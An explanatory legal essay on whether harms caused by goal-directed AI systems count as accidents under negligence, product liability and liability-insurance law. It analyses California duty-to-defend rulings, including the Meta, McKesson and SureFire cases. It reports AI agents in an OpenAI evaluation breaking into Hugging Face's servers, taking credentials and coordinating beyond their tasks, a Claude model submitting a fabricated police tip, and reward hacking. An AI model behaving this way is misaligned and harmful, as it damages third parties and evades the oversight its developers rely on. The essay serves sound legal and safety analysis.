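# Do harms from goal-directed AI systems count as accidents in law and insurance?

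## What is the problem, and which legal ideas does it involve?

A goal-directed AI system chooses its own steps towards an objective, whereas an ordinary program follows steps that somebody wrote in advance. A goal-directed system can therefore harm a person or a business through a step that nobody ordered. Whether that harm is an "accident" depends on which body of law applies. Many insurance policies cover only accidents, so this classification can determine whether the insurer pays. A court hearing a compensation claim usually asks instead whether the developer (the firm that built the system) or the deployer (the firm or person that put it to use) took reasonable care, or whether the product had a defect.

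### Two incidents from July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability by having a model find a weakness in software and use it to recover a hidden answer. OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards that make its public models refuse such work, to find out the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers on other companies' systems.

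The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained what OpenAI calls limited private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion and work out what had happened. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. The loss was confidential data and staff time, and there is no sign that anyone was injured or that any physical object was damaged.

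OpenAI has described the agents' conduct in two ways. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". In the August account, it called the same actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The July wording suggests that the models pursued their task too zealously, while the August wording suggests that they departed from it. A lawyer could use this difference in an argument.

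OpenAI published parts of the agents' written reasoning, which is just as mixed. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly out of scope, then added that the goal was the solution. Others recognized what was happening and declined to join in. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its post-mortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

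OpenAI also faulted itself. The monitoring it applied to many other uses of its models did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission as early as late May.

On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in a California state court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission, or caused the access, in breach of California's computer crime statute. The complaint also relies on section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from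 arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section does not by itself make anyone liable. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports a further allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and what it knew is still in dispute.

The other incident was much smaller. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating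 accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other episodes, some of them on US government websites. In some episodes, Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and in others it reached data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction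 instead of stopping". The false tip does not fit that description well, because the instructions had a gap and no restriction stood in the way.

The tip landed in a spam folder, so nobody is likely to win damages over it. If a detective had read it and the police had arrested an innocent neighbour, the neighbour would have a serious grievance and a reason to ask who should pay.

### How training produces an objective

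A modern AI model acquires its objective through training, rather than from code written by its developer. In reinforcement learning, which is used for much of the training of agents, a system attempts tasks many times and a grader, often itself a program, scores each attempt. The training process then adjusts the numbers inside the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system's learned objective is whatever it in fact pursues after training. This can differ from what the developer wanted because the score may be a poor measure of it, or because the system may learn to pursue something that only coincided with high scores during training.

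The standard example of what AI researchers call reward hacking comes from a boat-racing video game. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described it in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They wanted an agent that would win races, but they trained it on the game's score, which it earned by hitting targets along the course. Nothing in the software failed, but the agent never finished the race. It found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same few targets as they reappeared, and it kept doing so while crashing into other boats and catching fire. It still outscored human players by about 20 per cent on average.

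OpenAI says reward hacking was a primary cause of the Hugging Face incident. During one training run that contributed to the main model involved, attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment became more common. The training then reinforced these attempts, which OpenAI thinks may have made the later conduct more likely. Many agents had recovered the hidden answer days earlier, but they continued with the Hugging Face break-in because they had read online that the grader also checked how a model reached its answer. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

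The legal difficulty arises because people's choices about the test, the scoring and the level of supervision made something like the break-in more likely, even though no person chose the break-in itself.

### Malfunction, unwanted steps and unassigned goals

Discussions of these harms often mix three kinds of case. One is a malfunction, in which the system fails to do what it normally does, as when a sensor sticks and a warehouse robot drives into a shelf, or a program misplaces a decimal point in a drug dose. The harm serves no objective that the system was assigned or learned. Courts have long dealt with broken machines, and a broken AI system adds fairly little that is new.

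An unwanted step towards the assigned goal is different, because the system is working, perhaps very well. The false tip was such a step, since filling in a form was one way to carry out an example task on a web page. The same category includes three earlier episodes in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic's assessment was that the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". In an Associated Press report on the same episodes, Chan quoted a commentator named Gan, who thought nobody should be surprised by actions that "technically satisfy the objective" but fall outside what people intended. If Gan is right, that would weaken a developer's argument that the harm was unforeseeable.

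In the remaining kind of case, the system pursues a goal that nobody assigned. Researchers on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog give the examples of a model that disobeys a user in order to protect another model or to steer a human co-worker. Most of the evidence comes from experiments. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a paper Anthropic published in November 2025, in which an experimental model hid its intentions and sabotaged safety tools without being trained or instructed to do either.

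It can be hard in practice to tell an unwanted step from an unassigned goal. The Hugging Face incident began with agents trying to pass a test. Once they were exchanging messages, some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and started collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. One wrote that it had "diverged" from its original exercise. How the whole incident is classified therefore depends on which agents and which day are examined. A legal rule based on this distinction would need evidence of what each agent was pursuing and when, and only the developer is likely to have it.

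### The legal regimes

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In the United States and England, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a kind of harm that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen. Such a claim depends on facts like OpenAI's admission about the missing monitoring. However, courts in both countries are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss. This would be a much bigger obstacle for a claimant like Hugging Face than for a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot.

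Under product liability law, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by defects in what it supplies. Most US states distinguish manufacturing flaws from bad designs and inadequate warnings. A manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing flaw however careful it was, but many states judge designs and warnings by a test close to the one for carelessness. In England, a product is defective under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 if it is not as safe as people generally are entitled to expect. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive uses a similar test and expressly covers software, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. These rules are awkward to apply to the Hugging Face incident because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

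Strict liability holds people responsible for harm even if they were not careless and did not intend it. Most US states impose it for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and for harm done by wild animals. English law imposes it more narrowly, for example on keepers of dangerous species under the Animals Act 1971. Under the related rule of vicarious liability, an employer in either country is liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was not at fault.

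Liability insurance is a contract that becomes relevant when one of these rules requires someone to pay, or when a claimant alleges that it does. The insurer agrees to cover damages that the insured (the person or firm whose liability the policy covers) owes to others. Under the standard US business policy, the commercial general liability policy, the insurer also has a duty to defend, which means it must pay for the insured's legal defence. This policy covers bodily injury and property damage resulting from an "occurrence", which it defines as an accident. An accident is roughly an unexpected or unforeseen event, though the exact test varies by jurisdiction and contract.

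### "Accident" in law and in AI safety

Outside insurance, the word "accident" has legal force mainly where a statute or treaty uses it. The British Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897 gave workers compensation for injury "by accident", and in *Fenton v Thorley* (1903) the House of Lords, then England's highest court, interpreted this as a mishap that nobody expected or intended. On international flights, a treaty makes an airline liable for a passenger's bodily injury only if an accident caused it. The US Supreme Court held in *Air France v. Saks* (1985) that this requires an unusual or unexpected event external to the passenger. Neither definition depends on whether anyone was careless.

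Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence and product liability, mostly does not depend on the word "accident". A driver who glances at a phone and hits a cyclist has had an accident in the everyday sense, but the driver is still liable in negligence and the motor insurer still pays. Liability insurance would be of little use if harm caused by carelessness could not count as an accident.

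An AI developer that is sued has an incentive to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm and to tell its insurer that it did not expect the harm. It can say both without contradiction. The claimant has to be more careful, because proving too little foresight may defeat the negligence claim, while proving too much may give the insurer grounds to refuse payment. Without that payment, the developer may be unable to compensate the claimant.

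AI safety researchers use "accident" in another sense. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues applied it to unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from the poor design of an AI system. Researchers came to contrast accidents with misuse, where a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm. Both of the July incidents were accidents by that definition, though a court or an insurer might classify them differently. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that dividing risks into accidents and misuse leaves out structural risk, which arises when AI changes the pressures and incentives under which people act.

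David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, went further in a 2023 forum post, *Why I Hate the "Accident vs. Misuse" AI X-Risk Dichotomy*. He objected that, for the largest risks from AI, the division has no good place for people who see a danger and press on, perhaps because their competitors are doing the same. "Accident" makes the outcome sound like bad luck, and "misuse" requires someone who intends harm. The objection also applies fairly well to smaller harms. If the allegation against OpenAI is true, and the company knew during the tests that its agents were out of control, "accident" in the researchers' sense would still be correct, but the word would obscure the company's knowledge, which is what a court would most want to establish.

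## When does a liability policy treat harm as an accident?

A commercial general liability policy covers injury or damage only if an "occurrence" caused it, and the occurrence must be an accident. In *AIU Insurance Company v. McKesson Corporation* (2024), a case about a drug distributor in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the policies defined an occurrence as an accident, including repeated exposure to much the same harmful conditions. Such policies rarely define "accident", so judges have had to work out what it means, and judges in different US states disagree.

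A claim can fail on any of the three conditions. Hugging Face's loss of data and staff time would probably fail on the first. Suppose instead that a developer trains a warehouse robot to fill orders as fast as possible, and the robot takes a shortcut across a walkway and breaks a visiting electrician's leg. The electrician sues the developer, which asks its insurer to pay for lawyers. The electrician was plainly injured, so the insurer's answer will depend on whether the complaint describes an accident.

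An insurer's duty to defend is broad. In California, an insurer must defend if the facts in the complaint, or other facts it knows, leave any possibility of cover. The insured only has to show that the claim may fall within the policy, while the insurer must prove that it cannot. If the policy potentially covers one claim in a lawsuit, the insurer must generally defend the whole lawsuit. Several large companies accused of negligence have recently lost the argument that their insurers must pay for their lawyers, although a company could reasonably expect them to under these rules.

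### California's two-step test

The California Supreme Court describes an accident as an "unexpected, unforeseen, or undesigned happening or consequence". California's lower appeal courts have added that if the insured acted deliberately, there is no accident unless some "additional, unexpected, independent, and unforeseen happening" produced the damage. This narrows the Supreme Court's description, which on its own would seem to cover a deliberate act with an unexpected result.

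In McKesson's case, the Ninth Circuit turned these statements into a two-step test. A court first asks whether the complaint alleges "anything other than strictly deliberate conduct". If it does, the insurer will normally have to defend. If not, the court asks whether the complaint alleges an additional, unforeseen happening that may have produced the damage. The insurer avoids the duty to defend only if both answers are no.

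California's Court of Appeal has held that deliberately cutting trees is not an accident, even when the person who ordered the work was mistaken about who owned the land. In *Ghukasian v. Aegis Security Insurance Co.* (2022), a woman hired contractors to level some land and cut down trees, wrongly believing that the land was hers. In *Albert v. Mid-Century Insurance Co.* (2015), another owner had trees trimmed after making a similar mistake. The court found no accident in either case, because the workers had cut the trees they set out to cut. Albert suggested that a chainsaw might have slipped, which could have been an accident, but she had no evidence of it.

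### The claims against Meta

In *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court extended this reasoning to software design. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faced about 3,400 complaints on behalf of individual children, about 1,700 from school districts and local governments, and claims by 43 states. The claimants allege that Meta designed features of its platforms to maximise engagement by exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, and that it aimed these features at minors. The individual claimants seek damages for harms such as addiction, depression and self-harm, and the public bodies want to recover what they spent on the resulting mental health crisis.

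Meta's insurers mostly refused to pay for its defence, though they agreed to defend some individual claims while reserving the right to dispute cover. Hartford, one of the insurers, then sued in Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, for a declaration that it had no duty to defend Meta. Chubb and several other insurers sided with Hartford. The parties agreed that California law governed the meaning of "accident".

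Meta wanted the Delaware court to wait until the lawsuits in California had finished. It said it faced a "two-front war", because findings about its intentions in the insurance case could damage its defence in the others. Judge Sheldon Rennie refused because the complaints alone were enough to decide the insurance question. His ruling of 27 February 2026 therefore concerns only what the claimants alleged and contains no finding about what Meta did or intended. Claimants often have good reasons to allege that a defendant acted on purpose.

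Meta argued mainly that every group of claimants had accused it of some form of negligence, so a court might eventually hold it liable for mere carelessness, and that this possibility should entitle it to a defence. It said it had not intended anyone to become addicted or depressed. Even if it had been aware of some risk, it argued, knowing that a product can do harm is different from knowing that harm is practically certain. A California court had drawn that distinction in asbestos litigation. Meta also argued that other people had made the harmful posts and videos, and that it could not have foreseen them.

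The insurers replied that it did not matter whether Meta had wanted the harm, because Meta had chosen the features that allegedly caused it. Calling that choice negligent, they argued, did not make it an accident. They added that harmful posts were the predictable result of how Meta had built its platforms.

### Why the design choices were not accidents

Judge Rennie agreed with the insurers, setting aside the claimants' legal labels and looking at what they said Meta had done. A company can be negligent through a slip or by carrying out a careless plan exactly as intended, and the California test treats the second as deliberate conduct. Some claimants had written that Meta "should have known" of the danger. Judge Rennie read those words as helping to establish a foreseeable risk, which a negligence claim requires, and not as suggesting that Meta had built the features by mistake.

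The judge relied on earlier cases about opioids and guns. In *Travelers v. Actavis* (2017), claimants alleged that an opioid manufacturer had run a sophisticated and deceptive marketing campaign, and California's Court of Appeal held that such a campaign could only be deliberate. Claimants accused McKesson, an opioid distributor, of flooding the market and flouting safeguards. The Ninth Circuit thought it implausible that McKesson had done this by accident, and noted that the claimants had never alleged that it did.

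The gun case, *James River v. SureFire*, arose from a 2022 school shooting in Washington, DC. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Off the Hook for Defense Costs in School Shooting Suits* (2025) reports that survivors claimed the gunman had been influenced by the marketing of SureFire, a maker of firearm accessories. Their complaint called the shooting "foreseeable and entirely preventable", according to Simpson Thacher's *California Court Rules That Liability Insurer Has No Duty To Defend* (2025). A federal trial court in California held that SureFire's insurer did not have to defend the company. The survivors had challenged SureFire's marketing decisions and had not alleged a mistake such as a misprint in an advertisement.

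Meta needed to point to an allegation in the complaints that resembled the misprint or the slipping chainsaw, and Judge Rennie found that it had not.

The claims that Meta had failed to warn users did not help Meta either. The judge treated them as claims of misrepresentation, which California courts do not regard as an accident, and as inseparable from Meta's deliberate operation of its platforms. The judge added in a footnote that a failure to warn might, in another case, support a negligence claim distinct from deliberate conduct, but that Meta had not argued the point separately. An AI developer might do better with this argument, since a warning can be left out by oversight.

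Meta's lack of intent to harm also made no difference. Some older California decisions treated unintended harm as an accident. Judge Rennie read *Delgado*, a 2009 California Supreme Court decision, as ending that approach and making "accident" refer to the insured's act. This reading is hard to reconcile with that court's definition of "accident", which includes the word "consequence" and which the court repeated in 2018.

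California courts call the insured's subjective intent irrelevant, yet they keep asking what the insured was trying to achieve. Judge Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court acknowledged this "inherent tension" in a footnote and tentatively distinguished purpose from intent. Purpose is the insured's undeniable, high-level motive, such as selling guns, selling drugs or cutting trees. Intent is closer to the detail of who did what, when, how and why. A court identifies the purpose and compares the supposedly careless conduct with it. Meta's alleged purpose was to maximise engagement, so it could hardly have built features that served that purpose inadvertently.

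The distinction helps, but the result depends on how broadly a court describes the purpose. Almost everything a company does serves the purpose of making money. The short cut across the walkway served the robot developer's purpose if that purpose was to fill orders quickly, but defeated it if the purpose was to fill them quickly along marked routes.

### Was there an unforeseen happening?

To decide whether harm from a deliberate act was an accident, California courts ask whether something unforeseen intervened. In *State Farm v. Frake* (2011), a man who had deliberately struck another in the groin said he had not intended the injury. The Court of Appeal answered that harm of some kind was "completely foreseeable". In *Navigators v. Moorefield* (2016), a builder laid carpet tiles despite knowing about vapour from below, and moisture ruined the floor. The builder had underestimated the risk,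 but the court still found no accident.

Judge Rennie described the issue as causal proximity, meaning whether the injuries were foreseeable outcomes of Meta's design choices. Based on the complaints as written, the judge thought children did not become addicted by chance to platforms designed to hold their attention.

At this step, the electrician's allegation that the developer should have foreseen the danger could help the insurer argue that nothing unforeseen happened.

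Meta's argument about other people's posts also failed. Meta relied on a 2018 California case in which an employee's sexual assault could be an accident from the employer's point of view, but Judge Rennie found the opioid and gun cases more similar. In the opioid case, McKesson blamed doctors, pharmacists and drug users for the deaths, but the Ninth Circuit replied that the complaints described "functionally inevitable and entirely foreseeable results" of McKesson's own conduct. In the gun case, a mass shooting was not an independent happening, because the claimants said it depended on SureFire's advertising. Judge Rennie reasoned that Meta had allegedly built its platforms to deliver what users posted, so it could not call harmful posts a surprise.

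Finally, Meta pointed out that the claimants might amend their complaints. The judge accepted that an insurer must sometimes defend because the facts already alleged would support a new legal claim. But any amendment that helped Meta would need entirely new facts, and California law does not let an insured speculate about those.

### The KGM verdict and the appeals

A month later, on 25 March 2026, Meta lost one of the cases that its insurers had declined to defend, when a Los Angeles jury found it negligent in a suit brought by a claimant known as KGM. *Insurance Coverage Fallout in the Wake of Social Media Addiction Ruling* (Salimbene and Fliegel, 2026) reports that the jury held Meta and YouTube liable for millions of dollars and that Meta vowed to appeal. Meta asked the Delaware court to let it reargue the insurance case, arguing that the verdict showed a reasonable jury could regard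 its conduct as accidental.

On 13 May, Judge Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court denied Meta's request for reargument in *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026). The order explains that, under California law, a party can be liable for negligence without having had an "accident" for insurance purposes. It adds that the jury relied on evidence, whereas the duty to defend depends on the allegations and on what the insurer knew when the insured first asked for help. The order also stresses that the court had found only that the claimants alleged Meta deliberately built its platforms to maximise engagement, not that it had done so.

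A company can therefore be careless enough to lose at trial and still have no insurer paying its lawyers. Meta can afford to pay its own, but a small AI developer facing the same allegations might run out of money before the trial, which would not help the people suing it.

The ruling applies only to the insurers' duty to defend Meta, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026). The separate duty to pay damages could depend on what actually happened. Recamara (2026), in *Meta's insurers already won't defend it*, reports that 30 states were seeking more than $1 trillion from Meta in a trial that began in August. Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta and Snap Face Major Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction Claims*, describes another trial, brought by two teenagers.

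In the May order, Judge Rennie entered final judgment on the duty to defend, which allowed Meta to appeal at once. The only remaining dispute was Chubb's claim to recover defence costs it had already paid. Meta appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on 11 June (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling*, 2026). SureFire filed its notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit on 8 August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Gun Company Appeals Ruling for Insurer in School Shooting Case*). Both appeals appear to be undecided.

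Until the appeal courts rule, the Meta decision has weaker legal support than the number of cases suggests. The Ninth Circuit made its McKesson decision non-precedential, so later courts need not follow it. McKesson had asked the California Supreme Court to decide whether an insured's negligence can cause an accident when the insured acted deliberately but neither intended nor expected injury. United Policyholders (2024), a non-profit that argues for insured people and businesses, supported that request and called the law unsettled. A clear answer from that court could change the result for Meta, because the Delaware courts are applying California law.

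### States that look at the injury

In some other states, a deliberate act can be an accident if the insured did not expect or intend the injury. In *Liberty Mutual v. JM Smith* (2015), another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, applied South Carolina law to an opioid distributor that West Virginia had sued. The insurer argued that the state was alleging wilful misconduct. The court read the complaint as accusing distributors of failing to set up adequate systems for catching suspicious orders, which it called "the hallmark of negligence claims". The insurer had to defend the distributor because a jury or judge might find that it had harmed people accidentally by taking too little care.

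An Arkansas trial court took a similar approach in a 2023 case involving Walmart. Walmart had dispensed opioids intentionally, but the court held that this could still be an occurrence if the harm resulted from negligence and "was not expected or intended". United Policyholders, which advocates for policyholders, says that by early 2024 every court outside California that had considered such claims against distributors had found an accident or occurrence. The Ninth Circuit itself noted that a deliberate act can be an accident under Kentucky and South Carolina law if the injury is unintentional, but said that California law does not permit this conclusion.

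Law360's *Insurers Needn't Cover Retailer In 'Ghost Gun' Sale Suit* reports that a New York federal court released two insurers from defending a Missouri firearm retailer accused of contributing to gun violence by selling kits for making guns. The court held that the claimants had not alleged an accident.

Whether the robot developer is covered could depend on the state. In South Carolina, the broken leg would probably be an accident if the developer neither expected nor intended such an injury. In California, the insurer could reasonably argue that it was not an accident, especially if the electrician's complaint focused on the decision to train for speed.

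### Does the California test empty the policy?

Every company designs its products deliberately, so if deliberate design is enough to rule out an accident, a manufacturer's liability policy may cover very little. United Policyholders made this objection to the McKesson decision, arguing that under its reasoning no insurer would ever have to defend a California business over injuries arising from its normal operations. The Arkansas court raised a similar concern in Walmart's case, saying that insurance for distributing drugs would be "meaningless" if it did not cover foreseeable side effects.

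Malone and O'Neill (2026), lawyers who help policyholders recover from insurers, apply the objection to the Meta ruling in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*. On their reading, a company that designs a product carelessly, without meaning to hurt anyone, could lose its cover simply because designing is a deliberate process. They add that if a product succeeds in its business goal, an insurer can describe any harm that follows from that success as a foreseeable part of the plan. They allow that other courts may confine the ruling to products that maximise online engagement.

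Insurers reply that liability insurance protects a business against chance, and that a business plan working as intended is not chance. The Ninth Circuit also rejected McKesson's suggestion that it was being sued merely for shipping drugs to pharmacies. The claimants were suing over how it had allegedly shipped them, by hiding facts and ignoring risks. On this view, liability policies still cover ordinary business, misprints, slips and truly independent events.

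Whether an injury from a defective ladder counts as an accident may depend on how the defect arose. If a factory worker misses a weld and a rung snaps, the injury looks like an accident even in California, because nobody decided to sell a ladder with a missing weld. If an engineer misreads a table and specifies steel that is too thin, coverage is less certain, because the courts in the tree cases disregarded a mistaken belief. If managers choose thin steel to save money, the insurer can argue that they did what they intended.

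The test does leave some cover in the policy, so United Policyholders overstates the point. But the test could remove much of the cover for careless design, one of the main risks a manufacturer would want to insure. A software company would lose even more cover, because its product is almost entirely design.

The insurers' distinction also makes cover depend heavily on how the claimant's lawyer writes the complaint. In *Gray v. Zurich* (1966), the California Supreme Court warned that complaints tend to overstate matters and that claimants should not decide a defendant's cover. The Delaware ruling gives claimants much of that power. A lawyer who wants the robot developer's insurer to stay in the case has reason to allege that an engineer forgot to mark the walkway as off limits, if there is any basis for it, and to say less about the company's drive for speed.

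Policyholders' lawyers think judges are reading complaints too harshly. In Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Wins in Opioid Cases Loom Over Gun, Climate Liability*, Cléa Liquard of Covington & Burling calls the reading of the SureFire complaints "misguided and very cramped". Her firm also represented Meta in Delaware, so her view is not neutral. Still, the Fourth Circuit read a complaint about opioid distribution as alleging negligence where the insurer had seen only wilful misconduct, which suggests that coverage depends as much on how a court reads the complaint as on the rule it applies.

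### AI systems that maximise a target

The Meta ruling is most relevant to an AI system that does harm by achieving its target. Suppose a developer trains a companion chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible, and a lonely teenager becomes dependent on it and stops eating. The claim would closely resemble those against Meta, because people chose the target and the injury resulted from the system achieving it. If a California court adopted Judge Rennie's reasoning, the insurer would probably have no duty to defend the developer, even if nobody at the company wanted the teenager to be harmed.

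Whether harm counts as an accident is much less clear when a system takes a step that nobody planned. Recamara lists the features that the states object to, among them recommendation algorithms, infinite scroll, autoplay and frequent notifications. People at Meta had designed and released these features. The Delaware court did not have to consider software that had found its own way to reach a target, as the robot did when it crossed the walkway.

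An insurer would say that the developer deliberately trained the robot for speed and put it on the market, and that such training produces short cuts. It could call the short cuts "functionally inevitable", to use the Ninth Circuit's phrase. The developer could answer that it never decided to send a robot across a walkway, and that the robot's choice was the kind of additional happening that restores cover.

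The developer might have a better chance of coverage if it could point to a human mistake. If someone at Anthropic failed to think of forms when writing the instructions that led to the false tip in Philadelphia, the omission resembles a misprint more than a marketing strategy. Monitoring also did not run on OpenAI's tests. Leaving it off on purpose would be deliberate conduct, but forgetting to turn it on might not be. A claimant drafting a complaint is unlikely to know which happened.

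If no human made a mistake, the developer would have to rely on the system's own choice, and the word "independent" in the California test would be a serious obstacle. The gunman in SureFire's case was a stranger to the company and had a will of his own, yet the court did not treat the shooting as independent of SureFire's advertising. A robot that the developer built and trained is much less independent of the developer than the gunman was of SureFire.

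## Whose point of view decides whether a system's own choice was an accident?

The robot that cut across the walkway did so on purpose, in a loose sense, but its developer may not have known it would. Courts have dealt with a similar problem for more than a century, in cases where one person deliberately causes harm and someone else has to pay for it. The result depends on whose point of view the judges adopt, and they have sometimes classed a planned attack as an accident.

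### The victim's point of view

In *Board of Management of Trim Joint District School v Kelly* (1914), the House of Lords held by four votes to three that the death of a schoolmaster attacked by his pupils was an accident. His mother had sought compensation under the Workmen's Compensation Act 1906, which covered death by accident arising out of and in the course of employment. According to *Accidental Murder*, a press report of the time, the master had caught one pupil at the Irish industrial school stealing and had stopped others from playing in a shed. The boys planned an attack to "get even", and two of them fractured his skull. A jury found them guilty of manslaughter. The majority in the Lords asked whether the employee had expected or intended the injury, and the master plainly had not.

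Viscount Haldane, one of the majority, said in *Trim v Kelly* that judges should read the Act more generously towards workers than they would read an insurance contract. The decision therefore gives a developer little help against its own insurer. It could help an injured worker a good deal, because under a compensation scheme that takes the victim's point of view, a warehouse employee knocked down by the robot would not have to prove anything about the robot's objective.

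English motor insurance protects victims in another way. In *Hardy v Motor Insurers' Bureau* (1964), a driver sped off in a van, dragging a security officer with it. In *Gardner v Moore* (1984), a driver deliberately steered at a pedestrian on the pavement. Neither driver had insurance, and the courts held that the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates the victims of uninsured drivers, had to pay. Parliament required drivers to insure against liability for any use of a vehicle on a road, and the judges saw no reason to exclude criminal use. Had the drivers been insured, their victims could have claimed the insurance money even though the drivers themselves could not.

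The England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Churchill Insurance v Charlton* (2001) shows how much those victims owed to the statute. Jean Charlton was sitting in a parked car at a Bournemouth hotel when another driver, Sheridan Fisher, deliberately reversed into it. Fisher's policy covered liability "in the event of an accident". Lord Justice Laws thought the word could include a deliberate collision, Lord Justice Kennedy leaned the same way, and Lord Justice Rix disagreed. Charlton lost in any event. The hotel car park was not a road, so the statute gave her no direct claim and she had to rely on Fisher's rights under the policy. Fisher had none, because English public policy stops people from collecting insurance for their own intentional crimes. (Since 2000 the duty to insure has also applied in other public places, so a similar victim might now succeed.)

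Most developers whose systems injure someone will not have committed an intentional crime. But the electrician with the broken leg would be in a position similar to Charlton's, because an injured person generally has no better claim on a liability policy than the insured has, unless a statute provides otherwise.

### The insured's point of view

California courts decide whether an event was an accident from the insured's point of view, because the policy is a contract between the insurer and the insured. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Liberty Surplus Insurance Corporation v. Ledesma & Meyer Construction Company, Inc.* (2018). Ledesma & Meyer managed a construction project at a middle school. In 2003 it hired Darold Hecht as an assistant superintendent and assigned him to the site. In 2010 a 13-year-old pupil sued, alleging that Hecht had sexually abused her and that the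 company had been negligent in hiring, retaining and supervising him.

The company's insurer, Liberty, paid for its defence but asked a federal court to declare that it had no obligation to do so. The trial judge agreed with Liberty, finding that the hiring and supervision were too remote from the abuse to count as its cause. The judge also found that they were intentional, and that the company could not turn them into accidents by saying it had never wanted anyone to be hurt. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court what state law required.

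All seven justices held that the abuse could be an accident for the company. On causation, they applied California's ordinary tort rule, under which a defendant's conduct causes a harm if it was a "substantial factor" in it. Earlier cases had accepted that careless hiring could be a substantial factor in abuse by an employee. The alleged occurrence began with the company's negligence and ended with Hecht's act.

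The majority then turned to California's test for deliberate conduct, under which the result can be an accident if an unexpected and independent event intervenes. The company had hired Hecht deliberately, but from its point of view the abuse could be such an event.

None of this would have helped Hecht, since a California statute bars insurance for a person's own wilful acts. The court considered his intent separately from the company's position, as it had in *Minkler v. Safeco* (2010). In that case, a man sued his former Little League baseball coach for molesting him and the coach's mother for failing to prevent abuse in her home. An exclusion for intentional acts did not remove the mother's cover, because the claim against her concerned her own negligence.

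The justices also considered whether insurance would make employers less careful. They thought the threat of liability would remain a significant deterrent even if the employer was insured. They saw no overriding reason to deny an abused child compensation from a policy that a negligent employer had bought.

A negligent hiring claim in California normally requires proof that the employer knew, or should have known, that the employee posed a risk. The decision is therefore awkward for insurers, because the harm could count as an accident even if Ledesma & Meyer had missed a foreseeable danger. In the opioid and gun cases, by contrast, the fact that the harm was foreseeable counted heavily against cover.

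Justice Goodwin Liu agreed with the result but disagreed with the majority about what the accident was. The majority had repeated an earlier statement that "accident" refers to the insured's conduct. Liu pointed out that the company had deliberately hired, supervised and kept Hecht. In Liu's view, the accident was the abuse and the injury, seen from the company's point of view. If Liu is right, the robot developer's deliberate decision to train for speed matters less, and a court should ask whether the developer expected the robot to cross the walkway.

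Jeffrey Ehrlich, who argued the case for the company, reads the ruling broadly in *We meant it when we said it* (2018), as confirming that an accident can be the unintended consequence of a deliberate act. Liu's opinion supports this more clearly than the majority's does. The majority could rely on another person's act, so it did not have to decide whether there is an accident when the insured acts alone and is merely surprised by the result.

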